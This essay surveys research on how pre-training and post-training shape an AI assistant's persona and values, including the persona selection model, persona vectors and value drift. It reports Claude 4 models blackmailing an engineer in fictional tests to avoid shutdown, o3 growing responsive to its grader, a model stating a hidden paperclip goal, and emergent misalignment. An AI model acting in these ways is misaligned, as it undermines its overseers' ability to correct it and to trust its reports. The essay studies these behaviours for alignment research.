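In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose an explanation for why stories about AI would affect an assistant. They argue that a network that predicts novels, speeches and forum arguments has to model the people in them, including their beliefs and goals. In this view, pre-training produces something like an author who can write many characters. Post-training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

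They don't claim the idea is new. An earlier essay, *the void* (2025), argued that the assistant character began almost undefined, and that people's descriptions of language models filled in part of it.

In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, with each training example as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. For a character c, a prompt x and an answer y:

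P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on an example in which the reply to an ordinary request is a program with a security hole. This example would change the probabilities as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing this program | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 90% | 1% | 28% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 20% | 56% |
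| Malicious programmer | 1% | 50% | 16% |

The malicious character becomes 16 times as likely, which would explain emergent misalignment. With inoculation prompting, all three characters would supply the insecure code on request, so the example gives no evidence about which of them is the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but expect training to shift the Assistant in the same general way.

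Other odd results fit this explanation too. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Another model, trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, responded in German when told it was Pangolin, even though its training included no examples of such responses. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a line of reasoning about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. No developer would have rewarded that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

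If post-training selects from existing characters, traces of them should be visible inside the base model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for these traces in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). They had each checkpoint write about a man named Alex, described as cruel in some prompts and harmless in others. They then used the hidden states to compute a direction for cruelty, similar to the directions for truth and refusal. Adding this direction made the model's answers crueller.

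The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Directions from very early checkpoints could still steer the fully post-trained assistant, although the directions kept changing during pre-training. The direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. In post-training, DPO weakened the effects of the directions for evil and sycophancy the most, and RLVR had little further effect on them.

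Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes a similar experiment with a wide range of characters in three models. The direction that explained most of the variation ran from roles like consultant and analyst to roles like ghost and hermit. Marks and colleagues report that the same axis exists in the base models, before assistant training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions could be read as accurately from the internal states of base models as from those of tuned models.

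This is good evidence that post-training reuses what pre-training built. But Marks and colleagues warn that the reused parts of a network may also be the easiest to interpret with current methods, so the evidence that nothing else matters is weaker.

### What the account may leave out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network is like a simulation engine with no aims of its own, so understanding the character is enough to understand the behaviour. At the other, the network has alien aims and only plays the Assistant, a view often drawn as a tentacled monster in a friendly mask. Between these extremes, post-training could create a simple mechanism for switching characters. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might switch to whichever character held their attention, even if none of the characters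 aimed to keep users engaged.

One experiment shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Researchers wrote a user message in which the user tosses a coin to choose the assistant's next task, with heads for a dice problem and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model gave the two results roughly equal odds. The user tosses the coin, so a change confined to the Assistant's character wouldn't obviously affect the result.

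The account is also hard to refute, because it could explain almost any inhuman behaviour as a failure to portray the character. Models sometimes claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or contradict themselves about 3 + 5 in a way that few people would. Marks and colleagues plausibly attribute such errors to the network's limited ability to portray the character, much as a novelist might get the chemistry wrong in a chemist's dialogue.

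*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay, accepts the account as roughly true of current models but objects to relying on it for AI far more capable than people. Pre-training text contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so the network would have to extrapolate from human characters. The essay argues that extrapolation through heavy reward training would be very different from how people would choose to develop. It adds that some skills that reward training improves, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, have little to do with character.

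One commenter replied that the motives strengthened throughout training would probably persist as the model became more capable, since the model would never suddenly have to guess what a superintelligence is like. Another noted that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either.

The o3 checkpoints became more responsive to their grader during reward training. They seem to have acquired an aim from the training process itself, although it could also come from a familiar character, the student who works only for the exam. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to leave more room for aims that don't come from any character. But they had not noticed the character-based account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

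### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Studies of opinions on public questions find a larger role for post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics during training and recorded whether their answers were supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT changed these stances quickly. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points and the neutral share hardly changed.

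Preference training usually changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values, so training on them teaches the model little about values. Preference training did change stances when the researchers built pairs that differed clearly in values. The choice of method also matters. Even with a standard dataset, PPO raised supportive stances on climate change by 20 points, while DPO raised them by one.

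*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed 265 values through the training of Olmo 3 7B. Values related to safety rose during SFT, fell during DPO and changed little during RLVR. DPO also weakened the directions for evil and sycophancy in the same model. Both findings can be true, because a model can become more willing to help with a risky request and also harder to push into cruelty. Many of the safety values also mostly reflected whether a model refuses requests at all. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter version of the study, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the changes during DPO from the dataset alone, before any training. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

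The most controlled comparison comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. For each pair of groups they built 11 training sets, with the first group's answers making up anywhere from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, then trained on these sets in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. The researchers measured each model's leaning as:

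Agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match the majority answer in the first and second groups, respectively. If a model trained on 70% Democratic answers matches the Democratic majority on 80 questions and the Republican one on 20, its agreement is 0.8, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

On questions that the training data covered in different words, all the models amplified the imbalance. The amount of amplification depended more on the training sequence than on the base model. Amplification was smallest when GRPO came last, and larger after SFT alone or when DPO came last. Models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

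On questions that the data didn't cover, opinions moved in the same direction but less far, and they mostly stopped moving once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. Post-training can therefore largely decide the opinions it addresses directly, but it has a weaker effect on the rest. To extend a leaning to new questions, a model needs to have learned which opinions go together, most likely from pre-training text written by people who hold them. But Liu and colleagues didn't test this or measure the base models' own opinions.

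The order of training also had effects that a test of opinions alone would miss. Liu and colleagues took models that favoured Democratic answers after three stages of post-training and fine-tuned them on Republican ones. This flipped 28% of the matching answers if the first stage had also favoured Democratic answers, and 83% if it had favoured Republican ones. These stages were all post-training, but the result makes it more plausible that pre-training can have similar effects that a model's current opinions don't reveal. A balanced round of SFT removed an existing leaning, whereas a balanced round of DPO left it mostly in place.

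### Teaching Claude with documents and stories

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether some reward had encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model tools to use. In this unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have acted as its pre-training text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

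The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on examples that closely resembled the tests. They then tried conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
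| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with that reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the tests but also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Its quality depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

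Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations left by pre-training. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. With a large, well-made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly, with narration that explained its reasons. The improvement lasted through later reward training for harmlessness, which improved the models further.

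These results support the idea that text written like pre-training data can shape character, but they don't show that it works better than conversations. The documents and the advice data started from different baselines, and the advice data brought misbehaviour much closer to zero. Documents were clearly better at teaching the constitution's contents. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits also improved behaviour broadly, using rewards without such documents.

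The models also didn't fully adopt the new character. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### Shaping character early or late

Anthropic added its documents after pre-training had finished, so the experiment shows what late training can do. Tice and colleagues compared early and late training directly. Adding good examples throughout training gave a misalignment rate of 13.2% after post-training. Adding about a tenth as many in a short extra stage at the end gave almost the same rate, 15.2%, and reduced capability scores by two points instead of four. A developer can also repeat a short final stage many times, while each full training run in this study took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip.

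Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a much larger advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments, guided by a written constitution, into about 10% of the pre-training documents. Some models trained on these comments from the start of pre-training, and others only in its final stage. Both groups trained on the same comments and then had the same SFT.

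Models with 3 billion parameters made better choices in moral dilemmas that the comments had never covered when they trained on the comments early, while training on them late brought no improvement over ordinary pre-training. The gap between early and late training was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger one trained on 500 billion. The models trained on the comments early also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity. Late training worked as well as early training, or better, for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

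The two studies may disagree because they taught different things. Tice and colleagues used documents describing AIs facing the kinds of choice that appeared in the tests, and a model can learn such descriptions late in training, as it learns other facts. Minder and colleagues used comments on ordinary web pages, so the model had to work out what the comments implied for an AI's own decisions. Anthropic's stories complicate this explanation because they came late in training and still improved behaviour in situations they didn't describe. However, Anthropic's commercial models were probably far larger than 3 billion parameters, and larger models may need less help to generalise.

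The effects of early training also need suitable post-training to preserve them. Minder and colleagues wrote their SFT answers in the same voice as the comments, and the benefits shrank when they used ordinary answers. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that post-training eroded compassion learned in mid-training, by an amount that depended on the subject. By contrast, *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which models drifted back towards their pre-training tendencies after alignment, more strongly at larger scale. Neither study of early training included reward training on the models' own rollouts, so it is unclear how much of the early advantage would survive as much reward training as large labs now use.

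For now, late training is the better choice for behaviour that developers can describe and test, because it is cheap and they can revise it. The case for starting early is strongest for general values that have to hold in situations nobody anticipated. But if values learned early are harder to remove, mistakes learned early will be too, and a developer who finds a flaw in the constitution after pre-training may have to repeat the whole run to fix it.
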